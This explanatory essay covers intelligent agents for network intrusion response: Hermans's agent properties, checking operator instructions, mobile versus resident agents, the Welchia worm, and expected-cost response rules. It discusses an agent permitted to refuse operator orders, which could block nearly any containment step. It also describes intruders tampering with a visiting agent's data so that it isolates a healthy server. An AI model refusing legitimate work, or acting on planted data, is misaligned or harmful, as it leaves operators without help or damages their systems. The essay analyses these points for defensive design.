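# Intelligent agents in cyber defence: mobility, rationality, adaptation and the checking of operator instructions

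## What is an intelligent agent, and what does intrusion response require of it?

An intelligent agent is a program that observes its surroundings, pursues goals on someone's behalf and chooses actions that serve those goals. Since the 1990s, security researchers have worked on agents that respond to intrusions, or break-ins, on computer networks. Such an agent observes a network, chooses responses to an intrusion and carries out at least some of them itself. It takes orders from an operator, usually a security analyst or a system administrator. There is reason for the agent to act on these orders at once, because intruders move quickly, but also to check them first, because operators under pressure sometimes give orders that are mistaken, incomplete or ambiguous.

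In an invented but ordinary case, an accountant types her password into a counterfeit login page. Shortly after two in the morning, someone uses it to log in from a country she has never visited, and the company's monitoring software raises an alert. Over the next 15 minutes, the intruder searches a file server, finds the password of the service account that runs the nightly backups, and uses it to log in to a second server. The analyst on night duty, who has read only the first alert, orders the defensive agent to disable the accountant's account and take the file server off the network. He does not specify which of the company's two file servers he means, and he does not mention the backup account because he does not yet know that the intruder has it.

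### The stages of a response

Many organisations plan for security incidents using a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide's third revision, SP 800-61 (2025), organises the work by the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and the other three cover the incident itself. Detect means finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond means acting on a detected incident, and Recover means restoring the systems and operations it damaged. Lessons feed back into preparation throughout, whereas the previous revision put them in a separate final phase.

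Intrusion response is the work that follows detection, and it covers Respond and Recover. In the stolen-password case, it starts with analysis, in which the defenders work out which accounts the intruder holds and which machines the intruder has touched. Next is containment, which limits the intruder's reach, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. The defenders then remove the intruder, which may involve deleting a hidden program and changing every password the intruder could have read. Finally they recover, perhaps by rebuilding the file server from a clean backup. These steps overlap in practice, and defenders often return to containment after new analysis, as they would here once someone noticed the second login.

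Containment is the stage where a fast program can help most and where a bad order does damage soonest. Disconnecting the wrong file server stops the work of everyone who uses it and leaves the intruder in place.

### Scripts, agents and language-model agents

A company could automate part of this without an agent. A fixed script could disable any account that logs in from an unfamiliar country. It would have disabled the accountant's account in under a second, but it would have done nothing about the backup account, because that login came from inside the building.

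Björn Hermans's 1997 thesis on software agents for the Internet draws a similar distinction. In his account, a script maps a single input to a single output and then terminates, whereas an agent keeps running. He also distinguishes agents from daemons, the Unix background processes that activate when some measurement crosses a threshold. A daemon reacts in a simple way and does not get better at it. Much commercial "if this, then that" security software would count as a daemon by that test.

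Critics at the time objected that the word "agent" added nothing, since anything an agent did "can just as well be done in C", an ordinary programming language. Hermans reports the reply that the behaviour matters, not the language. That seems right, but it leaves open which behaviours count, and the field had not agreed on that. Hyacinth Nwana (1996), in *Software agents*, a survey from the telephone company BT's research laboratories, saw no chance of a consensus definition. When pressed, he defined an agent as a component of software or hardware that can act exactingly to accomplish tasks on behalf of its user. He also complained that sellers of "agents" tended to assume what they had to prove, and he thought truly smart agents did not yet exist.

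A more recent kind of agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a text plausibly. Other software passes alerts, logs and the operator's words to the model and turns its output into commands, such as querying a log or disabling an account. The software then returns the results to the model, which produces the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

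For the analyst, the most important difference is in how he gives his order. A script takes a machine name as a parameter and fails if he leaves it out. The agents of the 1990s were also strict about input. Hermans describes the Internet Softbot, a University of Washington program that fulfilled requests by issuing Unix commands. Its users filled in forms, which the program translated into a logical goal language, and it did not yet accept ordinary sentences. A language-model agent does accept them, so the analyst can tell it to "take the file server off the network" without naming the machine. The older interfaces largely prevented this kind of fault.

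### Hermans's two lists

Hermans offered no formal definition either, but gave two lists of characteristics and referred readers to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 survey of agent theory for a fuller treatment. The first list describes what he calls the weak notion of an agent, which he thought most scientists accepted.

| Property | What Hermans means by it | In the stolen-password case |
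|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent works without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state | It keeps tracking the intruder while the analyst reads the first alert |
| Social ability | It exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people | It asks an agent on the second server about recent logins |
| Reactivity | It perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes | It picks up the backup account's login within seconds |
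| Proactivity | It takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal | It looks for other machines that the backup account can open |
| Temporal continuity | It runs continuously | It is still watching after the analyst has turned to other alerts |
| Goal orientation | It splits a high-level task into smaller ones and orders them | It turns "keep the intruder out of the payroll system" into a sequence of steps |

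The second list belongs to a stronger notion of an agent, common among artificial-intelligence researchers, who describe agents in terms normally used for people, such as belief and intention. Hermans says that agents in this sense usually have one or more of five further characteristics, but that no agent has all of them. He offers the list only as an illustration and does not claim general agreement on it.

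*Mobility* is the ability to move around a network. A mobile defensive agent moves its running code from one machine to another, rather than just sending messages. Hermans took the idea from a paper on Telescript, a commercial technology for mobile programs, but he did not think every agent needed it. The Softbot did not move between machines, and he said that moving it would raise complicated security and privacy problems.

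*Benevolence* is the assumption that agents do not have conflicting goals, and that each will therefore always try to do what it is asked.

He defines *rationality*, crudely by his own admission, as the assumption that an agent acts to achieve its goals and not to prevent their achievement, as far as its beliefs permit. The qualification about beliefs matters in security, since an agent that isolates a healthy server because of a forged log entry has acted rationally on a false belief.

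*Adaptivity* here means that an agent should adjust to the habits, working methods and preferences of its user, rather than to an attacker. Hermans gives the example of Open Sesame!, a Macintosh program that watched for tasks its user repeated and offered to take them over. A defensive agent with this property might learn that a certain analyst always wants a copy of a machine's memory before anyone disconnects it. The property would not help the agent recognise a new method of attack. Nwana's short list of essential attributes (autonomy, cooperation and learning) comes closer to covering that ability, since his agents learn from interacting with an external environment. In the general sense of changing behaviour in response to experience, an agent can adapt to the attacker, the network or the user, but evidence that it adapts to one is weak evidence that it adapts to the other two.

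*Collaboration* is the last of the five and the one Hermans describes at most length. He writes that "an agent should not unthinkingly accept (and execute) instructions". It should allow for a human user who makes mistakes, such as giving an order with conflicting goals, omits important information or expresses himself ambiguously. To deal with these problems, the agent can question the user or consult a model of the user that it has built up over time. Hermans would also let it refuse a task that would put an unacceptably high load on the network or damage other users.

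Other writers use "collaboration" for agents that work with one another, so a plainer name for this property is instruction checking, which means testing an instruction for error, omission, ambiguity and conflict before acting on it. The analyst's order has at least two of these faults: it is ambiguous about the server and omits the backup account. A clarifying question is a question to the operator whose answer would change what the agent does next, such as "Which file server, the one in accounts or the one in engineering?" "Are you sure?" is usually not a clarifying question, because a tired analyst will say yes without learning anything.

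The Softbot's designers had already met this problem in a much less demanding setting. They noted that people find it difficult to give precise orders even with a good interface, and that human assistants cope by asking questions. Their program had only limited support for asking questions, but they were designing an interface that would let it ask while it continued to work. The ability to keep working is the most useful part of this design for intrusion response, because the intruder will not wait for the analyst to answer.

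Benevolence and collaboration conflict. Given the analyst's order, a benevolent agent, which always tries to do what the operator asks, would pick a file server and disconnect it, while a collaborative agent, which does not accept instructions unthinkingly, would stop and ask. Hermans lists both properties but does not discuss the conflict.

Part of the problem goes away if benevolence means serving the operator's goals rather than following his exact words. The analyst wants the intruder cut off, so an agent that shares this goal has good reason to question an order that would fail to achieve it. But this reading depends on the premise in Hermans's definition that goals do not conflict, and during an incident they often do. If the security team wants a server off the network while the sales team needs it to take orders, a program cannot be benevolent towards both.

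Refusal is harder still to reconcile with intrusion response. Hermans bases it on concern for people who share the network and people whom the action would damage. He cites David Eichmann's 1994 conference paper "Ethical Web Agents", and these grounds make sense for programs that collect pages from other people's web servers. They suit containment poorly because nearly every containment step damages some user. Disabling an account locks its owner out, and isolating a server interrupts everyone who depends on it. An agent that took Hermans's rule literally could refuse almost any useful order. Defenders therefore need a way to specify how much disruption is acceptable and who may accept it.

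Hermans also distinguishes "agency", the degree of autonomy and authority that people vest in an agent, from "intelligence", its degree of reasoning and learned behaviour. The two can vary independently, so a very capable program may have permission only to read logs while a crude script holds the administrator's password for the whole company. Authorised scope is a more exact term for agency. It covers the systems the agent is permitted to touch and the kinds of action it is permitted to take.

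### How the list reached cyber defence

Hermans wrote mainly about finding information. His eight application areas do not include security, but the first, systems and network management, is closely related to it. Its users were operators and administrators, and its existing agents were mostly "fixed function". He expected intelligent agents to detect patterns in a system's behaviour and react to them.

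Barrus and Rowe (1998), in *A Distributed Autonomous-Agent Network-Intrusion Detection and Response System*, proposed monitoring security-related activity across a network with a set of agents that work independently but cooperate with one another. Jansen, Mell and colleagues (1999) wrote a NIST report on using mobile agents to detect and respond to intrusions.

Later surveys tend to start from *Artificial intelligence in cyber defense*, a paper by Enn Tyugu of the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-linked research centre in Tallinn. Tyugu (2011) argued that people cannot handle the speed of events and the volume of data in network defence without considerable automation, but that automation with fixed decision rules is difficult to build against attacks that keep changing. He concluded that defenders need artificial intelligence methods, which bring flexibility and the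 ability to learn. His survey found useful applications already in use, above all neural networks used to protect the edge of a network, but he counted intelligent decision support among the unsolved problems. Şeker (2019), at the same centre, repeated both claims about automation in almost the same words.

The argument supports automation and learning, but it has no bearing on whether a program should question its operator. That idea appeared separately, in a review titled *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Combating Cyber Crimes* (Dilek, Çakır and Aydın, 2015). The review's table of the advantages that various techniques bring to intrusion detection and prevention lists mobility, helpfulness, rationality, adaptability and collaboration under intelligent agents. These are recognisably the five properties of Hermans's stronger list, in the same order.

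Dilek and colleagues, however, credit the list to a 2006 paper, "Mobile Intelligent Agents to Fight Cyber Intrusions", and do not cite Hermans. They name the paper's author as two people, J. Helano and M. Nogueira, but the reference list in Nogueira and Celestino Júnior's *Computação Autonômica Aplicada à Criminalística Computacional* shows that he is one person, José Helano Matos Nogueira of Brazil's Federal Police. His list is too similar to Hermans's for this to be chance, but he could have taken it from Hermans or from some writer in between.

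The 2015 table changes several of Hermans's properties. Adaptability now covers the environment as well as the user's preferences, which suits security better. Benevolence has become "helpfulness", and its meaning has nearly reversed. Hermans assumed that goals do not conflict, whereas the agents in the table have contradictory objectives but always attempt their tasks. Under collaboration, agents should still be aware that people make mistakes and leave things out, and should check inconsistencies with the user before accepting an instruction, but the table omits the permission to refuse. A similar list in slides from Accenture Security (2017), part of a large consulting firm, reduces collaboration to "awareness of human error".

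Instruction checking entered this literature as a desirable trait of agents in general, with no experiment behind it, so the table does not report a finding. Dilek and colleagues summarise more than a dozen agent systems for security, including one that contained computer worms in city-wide networks and several that protected power grids, but none of the summaries describes an agent that questioned an order. Some of the surrounding text leans the other way. Nogueira's own system, from the paper they credit for the checking property, countered attacks that flood a service with traffic, and according to the review it did so without human intervention. The review also lists minimal human supervision as a characteristic that a detection and prevention system should have.

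The same review gives a good reason for caution. A system that wrongly classifies legitimate activity as malicious will then stop or change that activity, and the review calls the likely results "very unfortunate". The risk grows as the agent is authorised to do more.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, Wirkuttis and Klein (2017) described "intelligent cyber police agents" that would monitor entire networks and give early warning. They argued that neither people nor artificial intelligence had proven successful alone, and that organisations should combine the two. *Ant-Based Cyber Security* (2011) had earlier described one such combination, in which human administrators give guidance while swarms of simple agents do the work that people cannot do quickly enough. A NATO research group later gave agents more independence in its reference architecture for mobile, largely autonomous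 agents on military networks.

### How fast a response has to be

All of these writers appeal to speed, but few of them quantify it. Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist known for early research on computer viruses, tried to in 1999. In *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences*, he simulated many attacks on defended networks, varying the skill of both sides and the defenders' response time. Later papers on automated response usually quote these results for a skilled attacker. With ten hours between detection and response, the attacker succeeded 80 per cent of the time, and with twenty hours, 95 per cent. With thirty hours, the attacker almost never failed, however good the administrator was. When the response was immediate and the administrator skilled, the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

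These numbers are now of historical interest, because they come from a model that depends on Cohen's assumptions about how long each step of an attack took on the networks and with the tools of the 1990s. The general result still applies. An attack is a chain of steps that each take time, so a response that arrives before the last step can still stop it, but if the response is delayed long enough, the defender's skill no longer makes a difference.

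The time involved has since fallen from hours to minutes. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first foothold on one machine and the first move to another. Its *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions in 2024 at 48 minutes, down from 62 the year before, and the fastest single case at 51 seconds. CrowdStrike sells products that promise a quick response, and its figures cover only intrusions that its own staff observed, so the average may not hold for networks in general.

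Cohen's results can't be used to work out an attacker's chance of success from CrowdStrike's 48-minute average, because the two measure different intervals. Cohen measured the time from detection to the defenders' response. CrowdStrike measures the time from the intruder's first foothold, which may come well before any alert, to the second machine, which is seldom the intruder's goal. CrowdStrike's newer figure is still more useful to an analyst on night duty, because it shows how long he has to contain a break-in. If the monitoring software takes twenty minutes to raise an alert and he takes another ten to reach it, he has eighteen minutes left to confine an average intruder to one machine.

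If the analyst answers a clarifying question in one minute, the exchange fits into that time, but not if the question has to wait for the day shift. The 51-second intruder would leave no time for any exchange with a human. When an answer would come too late, the agent could take an interim action, a limited and reversible step that reduces harm while it waits. For example, it could block new connections between the two file servers and the rest of the network for five minutes and ask the analyst which server he meant.

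## When does it help for a defensive agent to move between machines?

In the stolen-password case, the intruder uses the backup account to reach a second server while the analyst is still reading about the first. A mobile defensive agent on the first server could follow and continue its search there. But it would not need to move if the company had already installed a copy of the agent on the second server, or if the agent could send commands to that server remotely. Mobility helps only when moving works better than these alternatives, and such cases have turned out to be rare.

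### How an agent travels

A mobile agent needs a supporting program, which researchers call an agent platform, on every machine it visits. The platform receives agents, runs them and sends them on. In the stolen-password case, a move would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the login records on the first server, finds that the intruder has gone on to the second, and picks that as its next host.
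2. The platform suspends the agent and packs up its code and data. The data might include the name of the stolen account, the times of the logins and the address they came from.
3. The platform sends the package over an encrypted connection, with a digital signature that shows who approved the code and whether anyone has altered it since.
4. The platform on the second server checks the signature, establishes on whose behalf the agent is acting and decides what it may read and change.
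5. The agent resumes work. It searches the local logs and, if it has permission, disables the backup account.
6. It reports to the analyst or to a central server, then moves again, returns home or shuts down.

How the agent resumes after a move depends on what travelled with it. Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, a review of ten years of research on mobile code, distinguish strong from weak mobility. Under strong mobility, the agent's execution state, a record of the exact point the program had reached, travels too, so the agent continues from its next instruction. Under weak mobility, only the code and perhaps some data travel, and the program restarts on arrival. Java, the language of most mobile-agent systems, supports only weak mobility, so the programmer has to write the code that lets the agent resume its task. For example, an agent that has just asked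 the analyst which file server he meant has to record that it asked before it moves, or it might ask him again from the next machine.

A resident agent avoids all this. The company installs a copy on every host in advance, and the copies exchange messages. A central agent with remote tools runs on one machine and works on the others through their ordinary administration interfaces, for example by querying a log or setting a firewall to block an address. It can also send another machine a short script to run, a method that Carzaniga and colleagues call remote evaluation and that database queries have used for decades. The script runs only on that host and returns a result, while the central agent stays where it is and keeps track of the investigation.

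### The case for mobility

In their 1999 report for NIST, Jansen and colleagues argued for mobile agents in intrusion response mainly on grounds of cost, and did not claim that the agents could do anything fundamentally new. A good automated response needs security software on every host and network device, and they doubted that companies would pay to install and maintain one vendor's product everywhere. They suggested that a general-purpose agent platform might one day come with every computer, as Java interpreters already came with web browsers. Agents could then bring whatever security software an incident required.

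Tracing an attacker's path was one of the highest-rated uses of mobile agents. Intruders often log in through a chain of machines before they attack their target, so a defender has to work back along the chain, using the records on each host to determine where to look next. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency was already building a system to do this. Sensors on each host looked for possible signs of an intruder. When a sensor found one, a central manager sent a tracing agent to that host. The tracing agent launched a second agent to collect evidence there, then moved on to the machine the intruder seemed to have come from. A message board on each host kept tracing agents from duplicating each other's work.

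The system's developers considered it efficient and effective, but Jansen and colleagues give no measurements to support this. They add that a tracing agent could be defeated if the platform on a compromised host no longer works, so the agent has to compare evidence from several places. An intruder could also defeat it by encrypting each link separately, which can make the same traffic look different at every step.

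Another claimed benefit was that an agent could respond faster by acting near the source of trouble. An agent that reaches an attacked host early may find that the intruder has only an ordinary user's rights, and it could then block attempts to gain more. It could also shut the host down, or keep essential services running until an administrator takes over. Jansen and colleagues conceded that sending a short message to code already on the host will always be faster than sending an agent. But they answered that resident code can carry out only responses prepared in advance, and that keeping a full set of these up to date on every machine is a serious administrative burden. A new response has to cross the network at least once, and they thought a mobile agent would deliver it fastest. This is a reasonable argument for being able to send new code, but a much weaker one for agents that roam,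 because a central server could send the new code as a script.

Mobile agents might also survive the loss of the central server, since an agent that has already set out can finish its task without further orders. Mell and McLarnon (1999) took this idea furthest in *Mobile Agent Attack Resistant Distributed Hierarchical Intrusion Detection Systems*, proposing to turn the parts of an intrusion detection system into agents that move around the network at random so that an attacker cannot find them. If the attacker disables a platform, the remaining agents estimate which networks the attack came from and avoid them. Backups that hold all or part of the lost agents' state revive those agents.

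It is hard to make a mobile agent independent of a central machine. Jansen and colleagues note that Java agents usually fetch parts of their code from their home machine as they need them, so an agent running elsewhere may stop working if that machine fails. Some designers made every agent return to a central server between visits for security, which restored the dependence that mobility was meant to remove.

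The report ends by rating the importance of each line of research. It rates tracing attackers, isolating them and building systems that resist attack as "high", and reducing network load as "low". Jansen and colleagues call these ratings "extremely subjective".

### How much traffic does a mobile agent save?

The low rating for network load is reasonable, although saving traffic was one of the most common arguments for mobile agents. A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a company has 500 hosts, each with 2 GB of logs, and wants to know where the intruder has used the backup account. All traffic passes over a single 1-gigabit-per-second link, and the calculation ignores overheads.

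| Method | What crosses the network | Total | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all logs to a central server | 2 GB from each host | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours |
| Send a mobile agent to each host | 1 MB out and 0.1 MB back per host | 0.55 GB | 4.4 seconds |
| Send one agent round all 500 hosts | 1 MB of code, plus results that grow by 0.1 MB per host | 13 GB | 104 seconds |
| Query a resident agent on each host | 0.01 MB out and 0.1 MB back per host | 0.055 GB | 0.44 seconds |

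Sending 500 mobile agents moves about 1,800 times less data than copying the logs. But the saving comes from searching the logs where they are, which a resident agent also does, with a tenth of the mobile agents' traffic. The resident agent has to be installed, but only once, and at 1 MB per host the transfer takes only four seconds of link time. Mobile agents also need a platform installed before they can run. A central agent that sends each host a 0.01 MB script would match the resident agent's figures, provided the hosts accept such scripts.

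The single travelling agent does worse because it carries its findings with it. Carzaniga and colleagues had found in earlier work that this growing load could cancel the saving or even increase the total traffic. The load stays small if the agent can discard most of what it reads. For example, an agent looking for the busiest connection in a network needs to carry only the highest figure so far. Similarly, in the stolen-password case, an agent looking only for the earliest suspicious login would need to carry only the earliest one found so far.

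An agent that visits hosts in turn would still be slow. If each host takes four seconds to search its own logs, the agent needs 33 minutes to cover 500 hosts, which is longer than the 18 minutes the analyst had left in the earlier example. If the hosts all searched at once, they would finish in four seconds.

Many companies already copy their logs to a central server throughout the day, because an intruder who controls a host can delete the logs on it. An agent can search the central copy, and needs to reach the hosts themselves only for evidence the server doesn't hold, such as the contents of a machine's memory.

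### What an intruder can do to a visiting agent

Whoever controls a machine controls the programs that run on it, including any agent that moves there. A malicious host can change the agent's code or memory, after which the agent moves on and does harm under the identity of whoever sent it. Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents: Ten Reasons for Failure*, calls this "brainwashing" and thought it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to detect and prevent. An agent also cannot keep secrets from its host, which can read any password or signing key the agent has to use there without contacting its home machine.

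These objections matter more for defensive agents than for the shopping and search agents that most researchers had in mind. A shopping agent may never meet a malicious host, but a defensive agent visits machines because defenders suspect that an intruder controls them. If an intruder does control the machine, they can steal any administrator's password the agent carries and read its notes to learn which accounts the defenders suspect and which they have missed.

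Jansen and colleagues suggest that platforms accept only agents that a security administrator has signed, which would stop an attacker from altering the code. But the administrator cannot sign the agent's data in advance, because that data has to change as the agent works. An intruder could add a healthy payroll server to the agent's list of infected machines, and the agent's correctly signed code would then isolate the server.

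An intruder can tamper with a resident agent too. Jansen and colleagues see an advantage in mobile agents because each one arrives with a fresh copy of its checks and can come at an unpredictable time. But an intruder who has altered the platform can still prevent every arriving agent from detecting the intrusion. A corrupted resident agent gives false reports about one host, whereas a corrupted mobile agent may have permission to enter the next.

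A host that receives a mobile agent has to decide whether to trust it. Vigna points out that the identities it could consider include the agent's developer, the person who signed it, the person who sent it and the last machine it visited. It isn't clear which of these should determine the agent's permissions, and rules that took account of all of them would be complicated and easy to get wrong.

### Why simpler tools usually won

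Researchers have questioned the value of mobile agents almost since the agents were first developed. Chess, Harrison and Kershenbaum (1996) titled a paper *Mobile Agents: Are They a Good Idea?* According to Carzaniga and colleagues, Harrison and his co-authors argued that other methods could do anything a mobile agent could. On this view, a mobile agent is worth using only when it is faster, uses fewer resources or is more flexible for a particular job. In *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002) urged their own field to look beyond mobile agents to all forms of mobile code.

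Research on mobile agents shrank. Carzaniga and colleagues cite a count of 72 mobile-agent systems in 2000, but the field's main conference met for the last time in 2002, and in 2007 they could find virtually no real-world application. Simpler forms of mobile code had done much better. Web browsers were downloading programs with almost every page, and database users were still sending queries to the data.

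They think security was arguably the main reason for the failure, but they also blame the difficulty of managing programs that move between machines. An administrator can update a resident agent because he knows where it is. Replacing an outdated agent on some unknown machine is harder, and predicting what many such agents will do together is harder still.

This evidence has limits. Carzaniga and colleagues describe their 2007 review as largely a collection of personal opinions, and it is not independent of the 2004 paper, because Vigna worked on both. They also found a case where mobility can help a great deal. Conventional network management sends every exchange through one central station, which can become congested just when the network is in trouble. Agents that work away from the station relieve it, and intrusion response can create the same conditions. But resident agents would also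 relieve the station, and when Carzaniga and colleagues wrote, established products and commercial interests had already kept mobile agents out of network management.

### Welchia

The last of Vigna's ten reasons is that mobile agents resemble worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without permission. Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, seemed to be meant as a defence against another worm, Blaster, which had been spreading through a flaw in Windows. According to InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Welchia deleted Blaster from a machine, then tried to download and install Microsoft's repair for the flaw and restart the computer. It also looked for more machines to enter by sending pings, short messages used to check whether a machine is switched on.

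The security company Symantec reported "severe disruptions" inside large companies and blamed the flood of pings. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* blamed too many computers downloading the repair at once. Both would add traffic, and in either case the trouble came from the number of copies, even though each copy was doing something an administrator might have wanted.

*Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (Route Fifty, 2003) reports that the worm clogged internet access, email and some shared drives on the US Navy's unclassified network, although the Navy did not shut the network down. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, a message to a security mailing list, Nicholas Weaver (2003) cited a press report that three quarters of the network had been unusable, and he thought the case should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The Navy already had a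 safer way to repair its machines, and an official told Route Fifty that he wished it had sent out the Blaster repair two days earlier.

Welchia is weaker evidence against a well-built mobile agent than Weaver's phrase might suggest. It had no authorised scope, and nobody who ran the affected networks had approved it. A platform that accepted only signed agents would have rejected it. But a signature does not limit traffic, so an approved agent that copies itself freely could cause the same congestion. Jansen and colleagues warned in 1999 that a tracing system must avoid overwhelming the network with agents. In the same report, they suggested that agents could flood an attacking or attacked machine with traffic until an administrator had time to look at it. After Welchia, that suggestion looks risky, since the flood would also slow the administrator's connection.

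### Networks with broken links

Military networks seem better suited to mobile agents, because a vehicle or a soldier's radio may lose contact with headquarters for hours. However, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), part of NATO's work on defensive agents, uses "mobility" differently, to describe agents installed on things that move, such as vehicles, soldiers and missiles. Kott and colleagues expect such an agent to sit at one central point in the equipment's systems, with limited power and computing capacity. A lost connection severely impairs the agent if it depends on a distant computer for its orders or calculations.

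In the NATO reference architecture described in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019), an agent may have to work alone because its links are down or because the enemy could observe its messages. Where agents work together under a master agent, the equipment they protect carries client agents. A client can be a simple script that sends data and executes commands, or a full replica of the master that stays dormant until activated.

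A replica already in place can take over when the master is lost, without any code crossing the network at that moment. A mobile agent could not do this after a link had failed, because it would need that link to arrive. Of the old arguments for mobility, only the ability to keep working without a central server still applies, and a resident agent can have that ability too. Moving would still help if a link worked only in short bursts and the vehicle needed a kind of analysis that nobody had installed. The agent could cross in one burst, work while the link was down and report in the next. If the task needed only one visit, a script could do the same.

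### Language-model agents and their credentials

A defensive agent built around a large language model usually has little reason to move between machines and is awkward to move. The model usually stays on one machine or in a provider's data centre while its commands act on other machines, so it is a central agent with remote tools. This conclusion about the defenders of 2025 and 2026 is based on their general design rather than a count of products in use, and some companies may well run small models on individual hosts.

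Size is one obstacle to moving them. A modest model with eight billion parameters, the numbers set by training, takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending it to the 500 hosts in the log example would move 8,000 GB, eight times as much as copying all the logs. The agent's notes are far smaller. If one machine failed, the company could send the notes to another copy of the model, which could continue the investigation. This would provide much of what Mell and McLarnon wanted from their backups.

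An agent that stays in one place still poses the danger that Vigna saw in programs with a right to enter many machines. To act remotely, it needs credentials, such as passwords or access keys, that work on those machines. An intruder who captured these credentials could use them without moving any of the agent's code, just as the intruder in the stolen-password case could use the service account's password to open every server that the nightly backups reached. The company can reduce the damage by giving the agent one set of credentials for reading logs and another, which expires after a few minutes, for changing systems.

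## How does a goal-directed agent choose a response?

An agent with credentials for changing other machines has to decide when to use those credentials. Under Hermans's definition of rationality, the agent should act to achieve its goals as far as its beliefs permit. To turn this definition into a procedure, a designer has to express the goals as numbers for how bad each outcome would be, and the beliefs as probabilities.

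### The expected-cost rule

Take one of the two file servers in the stolen-password case. The agent does not know whether the intruder controls it. Four symbols describe the decision:

- *s* is the state of the server, either "compromised" (the intruder controls it) or "clean".
- *b(s)* is the agent's belief, the probability it assigns to state *s*.
- *a* is an action the agent could take.
- *C(s, a)* is the cost of taking action *a* when the server is in state *s*.

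The expected cost of an action, *EC(a)*, is the average of its costs in the possible states, weighted by how probable each state is:

*EC(a)* = Σₛ *b(s)* × *C(s, a)*

Σₛ means "add up over all states *s*". The rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

The server is either compromised or clean, so if *p* is the probability that it is compromised, 1 − *p* is the probability that it is clean. The losses below are invented and could be measured in hours of work.

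| Action | Cost if compromised | Cost if clean | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Restrict outbound traffic | 35 | 5 | 5 + 30*p* |
| Isolate the server | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Restricting outbound traffic makes it harder for the intruder to copy files out of the company, but the intruder can still damage them. It also inconveniences staff who send files to customers, a loss of 5 whether or not there is an intruder. Isolating the server stops the intruder but also prevents everyone else from using it.

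Doing nothing and restricting traffic have the same expected loss when 100*p* = 5 + 30*p*, which gives *p* = 5/70, or about 0.07. Restricting and isolating have the same expected loss when 5 + 30*p* = 20, which gives *p* = 0.5. The agent should therefore leave the server alone when *p* is below 0.07, restrict its traffic between 0.07 and 0.5, and isolate it above 0.5. At *p* = 0.6, the expected losses of the three actions are 60, 23 and 20, so the agent isolates the server.

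If the agent could not restrict traffic, it would isolate the server as soon as *p* passed 0.2, where 100*p* reaches 20. Having a more limited action available lets it wait for much stronger evidence before isolating the server. The exact value of *p* matters little near a threshold. If the agent isolates the server at an estimated 0.6 when a better estimate would have been 0.45, its expected loss is 20 instead of 18.5.

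Errors in the costs can matter more. Suppose it is payday and isolating the server would cost 40. Restricting traffic costs at most 35, even when the server is certainly compromised, so the agent would never isolate it. In war, the costs shift towards stronger action. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, accepts that a military agent may "break" the computer it protects, and argues that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. If the harm from an intruder on the server were ten times greater and the cost of disruption stayed the same, the agent would isolate the server at *p* = 0.05.

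### Why real incidents are harder

In the file-server example, the agent considers one machine, takes one action and treats the intruder as a fixed hazard. A real network has far more possible states. If each of 33 machines is either compromised or clean, there are 2³³ combinations, or about 8.6 billion. The agent cannot observe the true state directly. It has only alerts, logs and measurements, some of which may be missing or forged.

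Each action also affects what the agent can do and learn next. If it restricts the server's traffic, it can keep watching the intruder and may discover the stolen backup account. If it isolates the server, it ends the damage there but alerts the intruder, who may hurry to use the backup account elsewhere. The agent therefore has to compare sequences of actions, including what it would learn at each step.

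Researchers usually describe this kind of problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. The network is in some hidden state. The agent takes an action and incurs a penalty that depends on both the action and the state. The network then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives an observation, such as an alert, that gives a clue to the new state. The agent updates its belief about the state and chooses again. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, regardless of how the network reached the present state.

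*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) applies this model to operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. At time *t*, the network is in state *Sₜ*, and the defender takes action *Dₜ* and pays cost *Cₜ*. The belief *bₜ(s)* is the probability that *Sₜ* = *s*, given all the observations and actions so far. The defender tries to minimise the expected value of the total cost *J* over *T* steps:

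*J* = *C*₁ + γ*C*₂ + γ²*C*₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹*C*_T

The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and a value below 1 gives later costs less weight. With *T* = 1, this reduces to the file-server rule.

The agent updates its belief by comparing how likely the new observation is under each state. Suppose it starts at *p* = 0.3 and then sees the file server send a large batch of files abroad. If 70 per cent of compromised servers and 20 per cent of clean ones do this, the new probability is (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6. The agent therefore switches from restricting traffic to isolating the server.

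An agent that considers long-term effects may decide against a response that seems obvious. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) analyses a very simple model in which an attack passes through several steps, and both defensive responses and resets after a successful attack sometimes fail. Even with perfect detectors, not responding during an attack can be better in the long run, because constant countermeasures can do more harm than occasional security failures. This result depends on how attacks develop and how well the responses work, so it does not justify inaction in general. It does show that "do nothing" should be one of the agent's options even when the agent is sure of an attack.

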